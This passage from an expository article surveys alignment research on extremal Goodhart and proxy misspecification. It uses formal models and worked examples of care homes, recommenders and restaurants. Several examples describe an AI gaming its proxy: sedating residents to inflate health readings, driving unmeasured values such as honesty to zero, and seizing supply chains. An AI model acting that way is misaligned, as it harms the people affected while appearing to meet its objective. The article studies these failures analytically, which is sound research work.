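# Extremal Goodhart effects when an AI meets most but not all of a value specification

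## What a value specification is and how optimisation strains it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People cannot write those goals down in full, so designers give a system an approximation, either a formula or a model trained on human judgements, and the system searches for actions that score well on it. The approximation may agree with human judgement in nearly every case anyone has checked and still fail badly under a strong search, because a strong search tends to end in unusual states of the world that nobody has checked. Researchers call this failure extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is one route to the outcome described by value fragility, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 claim that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values yields little of what is good by the right values.

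### The parts of the model

Formal work on the subject often describes a state of the world as a list of numbers. Each number, called a value coordinate, measures one aspect of the world that people care about, such as health or freedom. True utility is the function that scores how good a state is from the whole list. Nobody has written this function down. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the model requires less realism about true utility than one might think, because some of the results need only a ranking of states from worse to better, not a unique number for each.

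The AI's value specification is a list of coordinates, a way to measure each one, and weights that set how the coordinates trade off against each other. Together these define the proxy, the function the AI maximises in place of true utility.

Suppose an AI runs a care home where four coordinates matter: the residents' health, their freedom, the variety of their days, and the staff's honesty towards them. Each coordinate has a floor, or lowest possible value, of 0. Money and staff time are limited, so only some states (combinations of the four values) are possible, and these form the feasible set. Suppose a state is feasible if the squares of its coordinates add up to at most 400, so that each further point on a coordinate uses more of the limit than the last. If true utility is the sum of the coordinates, the best feasible state has 10 on each, for a total of 40.

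States whose squared coordinates add up to exactly 400 make up the Pareto frontier, where no coordinate can rise without another falling. Most real care homes sit well inside it. There, better management improves all four coordinates at once, so they rise and fall together across ordinary homes. That correlation no longer holds when a system is strong enough to reach the frontier.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process concentrates on the states that its proxy scores highest. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define it formally. Their optimiser starts from a probability distribution over states and has a power k. At k = 0 it leaves the distribution unchanged. As k grows, the expected proxy score never falls, and in the limit all the probability sits on states with scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. One example is the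 Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g is the proxy, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For trained systems, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, define it more loosely as the range of behaviours the system can effectively search, which grows with larger models, longer training, finer control and better sensors.

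Without optimisation pressure, even a hopeless specification does little damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a humanoid robot whose actions come from an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there. If the robot is superintelligent and an untrained network supplies its goal instead, it rearranges the world into whatever scores well, and people are unlikely to survive this unharmed. Neither robot has any information about what people want, so the harm comes entirely from the second robot's competence.

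### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with spreading it.

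*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Someone who picks the care home with the highest inspection score is selecting partly for quality and partly for luck on the day. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection for the proxy leads to states unlike those in which people saw the proxy and goal agree. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal, as when a manager edits the inspection record. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims, such as a contractor who learns how inspectors score and games the scoring.

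Some writers dispute this list of Goodhart variants. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, argues that regressional Goodhart is not a form of Goodhart's law and that the taxonomy omits cases in which one party acts on another's behalf. Fronsdal's *A Model of Goodhart's Law* does not treat the adversarial variant as a separate mechanism, because an adversary has to work through one of the others.

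The rest of this section relies mainly on the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart. Let G be the goal and M the measure. In the regressional case M = G + noise, where the noise follows a normal distribution. A very high M is then due partly to a high G and partly to chance, so G rises with M but falls short of it. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, among cases where M exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal is about m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the noise and c the covariance between them (all quantities have an average of zero). With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is three quarters, so G should average around 15 when M is above 20 and around 30 when M is above 40. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart, in which selecting for higher M keeps raising the expected goal even though the correlation between G and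 M within the selected group shrinks towards zero. That increase is no longer guaranteed if the error can be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution.

For extremal Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant offer a model with a change of regime at a threshold a:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

If x and y are constants, G jumps at the threshold (downwards if y is smaller) and then climbs again. For the relation to reverse, y has to fall faster than M rises. In the care home, suppose the AI measures health from a set of vital signs, and the budget limits this reading just as it limited health before. Readings up to 12 are accurate. Beyond 12, the extra points come from sedation and over-treatment, and true health is 24 minus the reading, so a = 12, x = 0 and y = 24 − 2M. With a budget of 400, the AI settles on a reading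 of 10 and nobody finds a fault. With four times the budget, a more capable AI raises the reading to 20, while true health drops to 4. At a budget of 2,304, the reading is 24 and true health is 0, its minimum. The specification had the right coordinates and weights throughout, and its measure of health was exact wherever anyone had been able to test it.

Extremal Goodhart effects can occur without a sharp boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe model insufficiency, in which a designer fits a simple formula to ordinary cases and leaves out terms that are tiny in those cases. If the true relationship is G = M − 0.01M², then the formula G = M is off by at most 0.25 as long as M stays below 5. But the true value of G peaks at 25 when M is 50, and falls back to 0 when M reaches 100.

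Fronsdal describes the same contrast geometrically, comparing the direction in which the proxy rises fastest with the direction in which the goal does. While the angle between them is under 90 degrees, a small step along the proxy's direction still improves the goal, though less than it could. Past 90 degrees, each step lowers the goal. Fronsdal trained a small neural network on ten noisy data points. Its error on fresh data fell for the first ten passes through the training set, then began to rise as the angle between the training (proxy) and test (goal) directions passed 90 degrees.

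*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. In the regressional case, someone who knows the variances can multiply by three quarters to get an unbiased estimate. Data from readings below 12 provide no such correction for readings of 20, so extremal failures tend to come with little warning.

### Russell's remark and what it assumes

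The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a much-quoted reason to expect optimisation to reach extreme states. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he wrote that a system optimising over n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

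The "often" is needed partly because the effect depends on the variables competing for resources. In the care home, honesty takes staff time that could go to health, so an AI whose proxy omits honesty gains by reducing it to its floor. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this as a theorem, and the care home example borrows its floors and resource limit. If a variable uses no resources that could raise the proxy, the optimiser has no reason to change it.

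The system must also have an unusual aim. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* illustrates this with a widget factory. An AI that maximises output gains by taking over the world. An AI that aims for just 15 widgets can also have an extreme aim, even though it seems able to do its job and leave everything else alone, because output fluctuates. The expected squared distance from 15 equals the variance of output plus the squared gap between average output and 15. An AI minimising this quantity can close the gap through ordinary work, but pushing the variance towards zero is an extreme aim that favours building excess capacity, controlling the supply chain and removing people who might interfere.

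Pushing the specified values to an extreme does harm only if the resulting state is worse than the present one. Neth gives an example with two coordinates, happiness x and beauty y, each with a floor of 0. The budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and true utility is x + y. An AI that maximises happiness alone finishes at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it started at (2, 2). Neth's condition for harm, which he calls Actual Balance, is that some omitted coordinate is currently above its floor and that every feasible state with that coordinate at its floor is worse than the present one. This is plausible for health or freedom but less obvious for the hundredth item on a long list, and an argument that any omission is ruinous would have to cover that item too.

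### What "mostly right" can mean

A specification can go wrong by omitting a coordinate. Even if it includes every coordinate, it can trade them off at the wrong rates or measure one badly in unusual states, as the vital signs did. The table shows what the care-home AI chooses when its proxy is a weighted sum, with the original budget of 400 and accurate measures. The last two columns give the outcome's score under two candidates for true utility.

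| Specification | Health | Freedom | Variety | Honesty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, equal weights | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10,000 |
| Honesty missing | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 | 34.6 | 0 |
| Health weighted three times too heavily | 17.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 34.6 | 3,333 |

The damage an error does depends as much on the true utility function as on the error. If people value the sum, the missing coordinate and the tripled weight cause the same loss, about 13%. If they value the product, a home without any honesty is worthless however healthy its residents are, so the omission loses all the value and the tripled weight loses two thirds of it.

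The literature classifies these errors in slightly different ways. Neth calls a proxy with missing coordinates a subset proxy, and distinguishes it from proxies with the wrong weights and proxies that track a different quantity correlated with the goal. Cross and colleagues use "tradeoff proxy" for one that rises with every coordinate but trades them off at its own rates. Optimising such a proxy at least leads to the Pareto frontier, though perhaps to a poor point on it. Pan and colleagues sort their cases, with examples from traffic control, into misweighting (too small a penalty for acceleration), ontological errors (average speed in place of commuting time) and errors of scope (measuring speed only on highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets). Their ontological class also includes a plain case of a missing coordinate, an epidemic-control proxy that ignores political cost.

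"99% correct" could therefore mean very different things. Suppose there are 100 coordinates, again with a limit on the sum of their squares, and the ideal is 10 on each, for a sum of 1,000. If the specification omits one coordinate, the AI leaves that coordinate at 0 and reaches a sum of about 995. If the specification includes them all but misjudges every weight by 10%, half too high and half too low, the AI also reaches about 995, with every coordinate near 9 or 11. The two errors reduce the sum equally, but a count of correct coordinates would rate the first specification 99% right and the second entirely wrong. If value is the product of the coordinates instead, the omission reduces it to zero, while the misjudged weights still give about 37% of the maximum.

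The percentage might instead refer to states of the world. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an AI sets two switches for two trains. People rate the four possible outcomes 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with the 0 for a crash. The AI's proxy matches the first three ratings but gives the crash 1.0. If the Boltzmann optimiser uses this proxy and starts with equal probabilities, the expected human rating falls from 0.5 at k = 0 to 0.26 at k = 10 and under 0.01 at k = 50. With the correct ratings as its target, the same optimiser reaches 0.87 at k = 10. In a world of 100 states, a proxy built the same way is right about 99 of them and still leads to the worst one. Cross and colleagues prove that whenever people rate no state as perfect, tolerating even one wrong state permits such a proxy.

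Their theorem is about what can exist, and they say it gives no probability that training will produce it. The outcome depends heavily on which state the proxy gets wrong. A proxy that rated the crash 0.5 would also be wrong about one state in four, but an optimiser at full strength would still send both trains safely straight on.

Correlation is also an unreliable measure of how well a proxy captures what the designers want. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, five of nine faulty proxies led to a drop in true reward, the score for what the designers really wanted, even though proxy and true reward correlated positively in most of the settings. Marklund and colleagues instead measure how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward, which sets a minimum on how much the designers must have communicated. This avoids the choice between counting coordinates and counting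 states. But the total does not show which facts about human values are still missing, and the results of strong optimisation may depend on exactly those facts.

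## Value coordinates left out of the specification

Designers leave some coordinates out of a specification because nobody thought of them, and others because nobody can measure them well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content recommender, a system that ranks posts and videos for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to count. Engagement quality and diversity take money and effort to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. So the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement quality, leaving out diversity and community well-being and hoping that neither suffers.

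Economists had already studied this problem in human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, looked at employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and pupils' writing and speech in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well, and that the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the tasks competing with it get harder to measure. The problem arises because the tasks compete for the teacher's time, and the same kind of competition causes the problem in the model of AI systems below.

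### The model

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state s has L coordinates, and each coordinate i has a floor b_i. True utility U and the cost function C are both continuous and strictly increasing in every coordinate, so raising one coordinate while holding the others fixed increases both utility and cost. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0 and no coordinate is below its floor. The designers choose J of the L coordinates, with J < L, and write a proxy that depends only on those.

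The AI begins at some initial state and moves through feasible states until its proxy score approaches the highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the route, so their results apply to any optimisation algorithm whose score eventually approaches that value. For the same reason, the results describe only the end of the process, not how long it takes.

The model also contains no uncertainty. Neth shows that the results still hold if each number is the expected value of a coordinate, provided people care only about those expected values and not about how the coordinates vary together.

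### Why omitted coordinates fall to their floors

Theorem 1 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper applies to any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the coordinates it includes. If the AI's optimisation settles on a single state, every omitted coordinate is at its lowest possible value in that state.

To prove this, suppose the recommender settles on a state where community well-being is still above its floor. Lowering well-being slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged, because the score does not depend on well-being, and reduces the cost, because cost rises strictly with every coordinate. Since the cost function is continuous, the lower cost leaves room for some small increase in advertising revenue. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the original state did not maximize the proxy. The same argument works for any omitted coordinate.

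Besides competition for resources, the proof assumes that the proxy keeps rewarding extra revenue. An AI whose score stops rising once revenue hits a target has no use for the savings from reducing the omitted coordinate. The proof also assumes that the AI controls that coordinate well enough to push it to its minimum.

The proof does not depend on the assumption that true utility increases with every coordinate. Neth points out that Theorem 1 therefore also covers a proxy that people chose only because it correlates with what they want. Suppose people care only about x, and the AI maximises y because the two have usually been correlated. If x and y draw on the same resources, the AI drives x to its minimum, and the correlation disappears.

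An omitted coordinate can end at its floor without any loss of true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the outcome in Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal". One of Neth's examples has two coordinates with floors of 0, a budget of 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, and true utility x + 2y. A given level of x uses eight times as much of the budget as the same level of y, and people value x half as much. The best feasible state has x at 0 and y at about 3.58, and an AI that maximises y alone reaches the same state. Inferring harm from Theorem 1 therefore requires a further premise about how much the omitted coordinates matter.

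### What the omission costs

In the recommender example, true utility is the sum of the four coordinates, their squares can add up to at most 100, and every floor is 0. The best feasible state has 5 on each coordinate, for a total of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, the AI ends with about 7.07 on each of those and 0 on the other two, for a total of 14.1.

The table follows one route the AI might take, starting from a ranking with high diversity and well-being.

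| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late stage | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first, because the AI uses spare resources and moves effort to coordinates that had too little. The worst trade comes between the late stage and the end, when the proxy gains 0.14 and true utility loses 1.86. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar curve, in which utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly, and they report that people eventually end up worse off than at the start with every pair of proxy coordinates. This result depends on a good starting point. A recommender that began with 2, 2, 3 and 3, a total of 10, would still finish at 14.1 and leave people better off.

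When the proxy includes J of the L coordinates, the AI puts 10/√J on each of those J, for a total of 10√J. The best possible total is 10√L, so the AI achieves √(J/L) of the maximum. That is 71% when the proxy includes half the coordinates and 95% when it includes 90 out of 100. Since the total grows with the square root of the budget, a budget about 11% larger fully compensates for leaving out ten coordinates in a hundred, and a doubled budget compensates for leaving out half. If the recommender's world were typical, a capable AI with an incomplete specification might well be worth using.

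But this example works only for coordinates of zero or more, because the model requires cost to rise with every coordinate, and a squared cost rises as a coordinate drops below zero. A coordinate at −3 has a cost of 9, the same as one at +3. Pushing well-being below zero would therefore use up resources instead of freeing them, so the AI would stop at 0 even if the floor were far lower. Modeling a lower floor requires a cost function that keeps falling as a coordinate falls.

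### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which a low enough floor can make the loss arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for every u, the set of states that would be feasible without floors and have true utility of at least u is compact. A set of states is compact if it contains its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either infeasible or bad.

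Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation "u-costly" if true utility ends at u or below once the proxy score converges to its maximum. (If the score only keeps returning to its maximum, true utility must keep returning to u or below.) They prove that the compactness condition holds if and only if, for any level u, any proxy that omits something and any coordinate it omits, optimisation is u-costly whenever that coordinate's floor is low enough.

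The proof that compactness leads to harm works one utility level at a time. For a level of 10, the relevant states are the feasible ones that have true utility of at least 10 and satisfy the lower bounds on every coordinate except the omitted one. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. Lowering the omitted coordinate slightly from there frees resources to raise an included one, which pushes the proxy score above that of any state in the set. If the omitted coordinate's lower bound is low enough to permit this step, an AI that fully maximises the proxy must end in a state with true utility below 10. The same argument works for a level of −1,000, though the lower bound may then have to be much lower.

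For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that the set is not compact for some u. Then some coordinate can rise or fall forever while true utility stays at u or above, and one can construct a proxy that rewards moving it in that direction. In an example from Neth, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y. An AI that maximises y ends at x = 0 and y = 5 if the floor of x is 0, with true utility 10. If the floor is −10, it ends at x = −10 and y = 15, with true utility 20. The lower floor makes people better off because each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Leaving out y instead would be harmful, since an AI that maximises x reaches a true utility of 5 when the floor of y is 0, and −5 when it is −10. Compactness excludes worlds like this one, where some omissions are safe however low the floor is.

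To explain which worlds satisfy the condition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a coordinate as (∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i), the utility gained by increasing it slightly divided by the extra cost. In the recommender this is 1/(2s_i). At the late stage in the table, sensitivity is 0.07 for revenue and 0.5 for well-being, so a small amount of resources would produce seven times as much utility if moved from revenue to well-being. At the best state, all four sensitivities equal 0.1 and no such move increases utility.

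Their Proposition 1 lists conditions that together guarantee compactness. Utility and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each coordinate. The marginal cost of every coordinate must stay above a fixed positive number. The sensitivity of each coordinate must never increase as the coordinate rises, and must shrink towards zero. Suppose the state keeps moving in one direction. If no coordinate falls, the cost grows until it exceeds the available resources. If some coordinates fall to free resources for others, the rising ones add less and less utility per unit of resources, while the falling ones lose at least as much per unit as before, so total utility eventually declines without limit.

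This assumption of diminishing returns is stronger than its familiarity may suggest, because it also applies below zero. There it implies that, however far an omitted coordinate falls, each further unit lost matters at least as much as the one before.

### How the floor changes the result

An example with 100 coordinates shows how much the outcome depends on the omitted coordinate's floor. Suppose a coordinate at level s contributes 1 − e^(−s) to true utility, the levels can sum to at most 100, and the proxy is the total contribution of 99 coordinates. These assumptions satisfy all the conditions of Proposition 1. The world starts with every coordinate at 1, the best feasible state, where true utility is 63.2. The AI then lowers the omitted coordinate to its floor and spreads the freed resources evenly over the other 99.

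| State | Value of the 99 included coordinates | Value of the omitted coordinate | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 62.6 | 0.6 | 63.2 |
| End, floor 0 | 62.9 | 0 | 62.9 |
| End, floor −3 | 64.0 | −19.1 | 44.9 |
| End, floor −5 | 64.7 | −147.4 | −82.7 |

All three outcomes have the same specification, which covers 99 of 100 coordinates. Omitting one coordinate reduces true utility by less than half a percent when the floor is 0, but when the floor is −5 it leaves the world far worse than if every coordinate were at zero. The AI gains very little in any of the outcomes. Lowering the omitted coordinate from 1 to −5 adds only 2.1 to the proxy, while reducing that coordinate's contribution to true utility by 148.

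Extra resources do not always repair the damage either. With a floor of 0, a budget of 101 restores true utility to its starting level, and with a floor of −3, the AI needs about 173. With a floor of −5, no budget is enough, because the 99 included coordinates can add at most 99 in total and the omitted one subtracts 147. The argument that a powerful AI will create enough wealth to make up for what its designers forgot therefore holds only if the forgotten coordinates cannot fall very far in value.

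The zero on these scales is a convention. The loss depends on how far a coordinate can fall from its present level and how steeply value drops as it falls. A dinner menu that already offers the same meal every day cannot lose much more variety, but physical pain can get much worse than most people's present level. The exponential curve is also a modeling choice. If utility instead fell by one unit for each unit of s, a fall in the omitted coordinate from 1 to −5 would reduce utility by only 6.

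By Theorem 2, utility will fall below any given level if the floor is low enough. In the table, a floor of −3 is low enough for a level of 50, and a floor of −5 is low enough for a level of 0. But with the floor fixed at −5, utility falls to −82.7 and no further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write in their introduction that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy "eventually leads the principal to be arbitrarily worse off", but their theorem supports this only if the floor can be arbitrarily low.

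### Neth's objections and his alternative conditions

Neth accepts both theorems but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. He finds it too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

The condition is too weak because it does not guarantee harm at the actual floors. It holds in his main example, the trade-off between happiness x and beauty y from the previous section, yet an AI that maximises x alone leaves people slightly better off if the world began at (2, 2). The high floor on y protects them by stopping the AI from lowering y further. A floor of −0.3 would turn the small gain into a small loss, with a final total of 3.96, and a floor of −3 would leave a total of 1.3.

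Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge the role of the floor, though with varying emphasis. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to their paper, presents compactness as the key criterion in Theorem 2. The main paper lists two, adding the low floor as the second. Neth's point is that someone who knows only that the condition holds cannot tell whether a given omission will hurt anyone.

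Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every true utility function with a lower limit. Suppose utility can never fall below 0. Then every feasible state has utility of at least 0. If coordinates have no lower limits, the set of these states is unbounded, because a coordinate can always fall further, and so the set is not compact. Neth finds this restriction implausible, since proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He adds that unbounded utility functions cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

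He demonstrates this by replacing x + y in the main example with 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states exactly as before. The best state, at about (3.32, 3.32), now scores 0.999, the start at (3, 3) scores 0.998, and the AI's final state scores 0.986. Optimisation still makes things worse, but compactness fails. The example is consistent with Theorem 2, which concerns unlimited losses that a bounded function cannot have, but it shows that a theory of unlimited loss misses many ordinary failures.

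Neth proposes two conditions in its place. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, requires every feasible state that maximises true utility to have at least one omitted coordinate above its floor. By Theorem 1, the AI's final state has all the omitted coordinates at their floors, so under Minimal Balance it cannot maximise true utility. Neth argues for the condition heuristically, treating the coordinates as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy represents only some of the parties, and a fair settlement would seldom leave every unrepresented party with the bare minimum. The example with the expensive, little-valued x, where the omission did no harm, violates Minimal Balance.

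An AI can fall short of the best feasible state without doing much harm. It would do so, for example, if it cured most diseases but left the world slightly less beautiful than it could have been. The previous section therefore introduced a stronger condition, Actual Balance, under which driving some omitted coordinate to its floor always leaves the world worse than it is now. Neth's example satisfies this condition when the world starts at (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but violates it when the world starts at (2, 2).

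Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance because the best feasible state is at least as good as the present one, which is better than every state with a given coordinate at its floor. The best state must therefore have that coordinate above its floor. Actual Balance depends only on how states are ranked, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best, whereas rescaling utility can change compactness even if the ranking stays the same.

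Neth defends Actual Balance on the grounds that the world is already fairly well-rounded and that people should be slow to change it radically when they cannot measure everything that matters. He gives the example of an academic department that maximises its publication count. The department can perhaps accept slightly less significant papers if it publishes many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all.

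The condition gets harder to satisfy as the AI becomes more capable, because it has to hold for every state the AI can reach. In the 100-coordinate case with a floor of 0, it holds narrowly, since the starting state is worth 63.2 and the AI's result is worth 62.9. If every coordinate had started at 0.9, with a tenth of the budget unused, the starting state would have been worth 59.3 and the AI would have improved on it. With a floor of −5, the condition holds from either start and with any budget. So the argument from Actual Balance is strongest for coordinates that can get very bad, which are also the ones for which Theorem 2 has some force.

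Neither condition measures the size of the harm, so Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the AI's final state. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the present state minus that of the final state. In his example, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 if the world starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, if it starts at (2, 2). In the 100-coordinate case, the world starts at its best state, so the two losses are equal. They are 0.3 with a floor of 0, 18.3 with a floor of −3, and 145.9 with a floor of −5.

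People should complete the specification and maximise true utility if the utility they give up to do so is less than the ideal proxy loss. Otherwise they do better to optimise the proxy, or to optimise nothing if the actual loss is positive. The exact scale of utility matters again, because people have to compare what they give up with the loss in the same units. Cross and colleagues also show that listing every coordinate does not guarantee a good outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study other remedies, such as holding the omitted coordinates fixed or revising the proxy during optimisation.

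### When the AI partly cares about what is missing

In the models so far, the AI gives no weight to an omitted coordinate. But many real teachers would encourage curiosity without a bonus for it, and a trained AI might likewise pick up some concern for things its evaluators never score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, include such concern in a model close to that of Holmstrom and Milgrom.

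Let w_i be the true weight of coordinate i and r_i its weight in the evaluation. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' real objective, drives the AI's behaviour. The AI acts as if an evaluated coordinate had weight λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i and an unevaluated one had weight (1 − λ)w_i. It divides a fixed amount of effort among the coordinates, with diminishing returns on each. Wang and Huang prove that an unevaluated coordinate never gets more effort than it would under the true weights. It gets strictly less if all coordinates respond to effort in the same way and each gets some effort.

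Giving a value too little weight is often much better than giving it none. In the recommender example, suppose all true weights and evaluation weights are 1. With λ = 0.5, the AI ends with 6.3 each on revenue and engagement quality, and 3.2 each on diversity and well-being, for a total of 19.0 out of a possible 20. With λ = 0.9 the total is 15.5, and as λ approaches 1 it falls toward 14.1, the total in the original model.

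Giving the omitted coordinate a small weight makes more difference when the floor is deep. In the 100-coordinate case with a floor of −5, an AI that gives the coordinate 10% of its true weight stops lowering it at about −1.3, and true utility ends at 60.8. With 1% of the true weight, the AI stops at about −3.6 and true utility ends at 30.1, compared with −82.7 when it gives the coordinate no weight. A small weight is effective because each further step down does more harm than the one before, which is also why complete neglect is so damaging. This holds only if the AI's slight concern tracks the true value of the coordinate all the way down, and the model does not show that training would produce such a concern.

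The AI puts some effort into an omitted coordinate, even one it gives little weight, if the first bit of effort is extremely useful, as in the recommender. If the usefulness of that first bit is limited, the AI may abandon the coordinate. In the 100-coordinate case with a floor of 0, this happens when the AI gives the omitted coordinate about 36% of its true weight or less.

Omitted coordinates can also benefit from work on the included ones. Wang and Huang give the example of careful reasoning, which makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so an evaluator who checks only accuracy also gets some coherence. In the recommender, suppose community well-being cannot fall below half of engagement quality because the same conversations produce both. An AI that maximises revenue plus quality then ends with a total of 16.4 instead of 14.1. It also moves some effort from quality to revenue,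 because producing quality now means producing well-being too, which uses resources without raising the proxy. Wang and Huang conclude that shared production reduces the neglect, but some remains as long as at least one unevaluated coordinate is not perfectly tied to the evaluated ones.

Wang and Huang also argue that the list of missing coordinates grows as AI systems gain tools, such as a web browser or a payment account. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. With T tools, and a fraction α of pairs that interact, there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 aspects to evaluate. If α is 0.5, there are about 33 aspects for 10 tools and 2,575 for 100. Engineers who can evaluate four aspects per tool would cover everything in the smaller system and about 16% in the larger one. Wang and Huang prove that coverage shrinks towards zero unless spending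 on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that α stays constant as tools are added. If each new tool interacts with only a handful of others, the number of aspects grows in proportion to the number of tools, and evaluators can keep up.

Designers may not need to list these aspects, since a single reward model can judge the whole result. Wang and Huang reply that a single score amounts to only one evaluated coordinate, but this confuses the number of scores with the number of things a score depends on. True utility is also a single number, and an AI that maximised it would neglect nothing. If a rater marks down a recommender because its users have become miserable, the score reflects community well-being even if no designer listed it.

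## Coordinates included but weighed against each other wrongly

A designer who lists everything people care about and measures all of it accurately still has to tell the AI how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. In a simple case from Neth, true utility is αx + βy, but nobody knows α or β, so the designers use x + y.

Current AI systems seem to trade values against each other at quite different rates. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports a test with more than 300,000 scenarios, each of which forces a language model to favour one value over another. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of them, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. The researchers chose the scenarios to provoke conflict, so we can infer little about ordinary requests from these fractions. The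 test cannot show which model is wrong, but if a scenario has a right answer, at least one of two models that disagree sharply must be wrong.

### Tradeoff proxies

Cross and colleagues study this kind of error in what they call the attributes framework. True utility is U(L₁, …, Lₙ), where L₁ to Lₙ are the coordinates and U is continuous and strictly increasing in each. A tradeoff proxy is any other function V of the same coordinates that is also continuous and strictly increasing in each. V can differ from U in every exchange rate between coordinates, and in how those rates change as a coordinate rises.

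Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, true utility ends up at η or below on average as optimisation pressure grows without limit. They prove in Theorem 6.1 that, for any bounded feasible set, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier has a true utility of η or less. In the worst case, then, the AI takes the world to the frontier point that people like least.

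It cannot do worse than that, because a state that maximises V must lie on the frontier. If another feasible state had more of one coordinate and no less of the others, V would be higher there.

The harder part of the proof is to show that every frontier point maximizes some tradeoff proxy. Given a frontier point s\*, the proof first scores each state s by the smallest of the differences sᵢ − s\*ᵢ. The point s\* scores 0, and every other feasible state scores below 0 because it falls short of s\* on at least one coordinate. This score is not yet a tradeoff proxy, since raising a coordinate that already exceeds its value in s\* leaves the score unchanged. Cross and colleagues therefore adjust it just enough that raising any coordinate raises the score and s\* still scores highest.

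Their example is a restaurant AI that buys ingredients and prepares meals on a fixed budget. Its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. Every point on the curved edge of the feasible set maximises some tradeoff proxy, including the point where the AI serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

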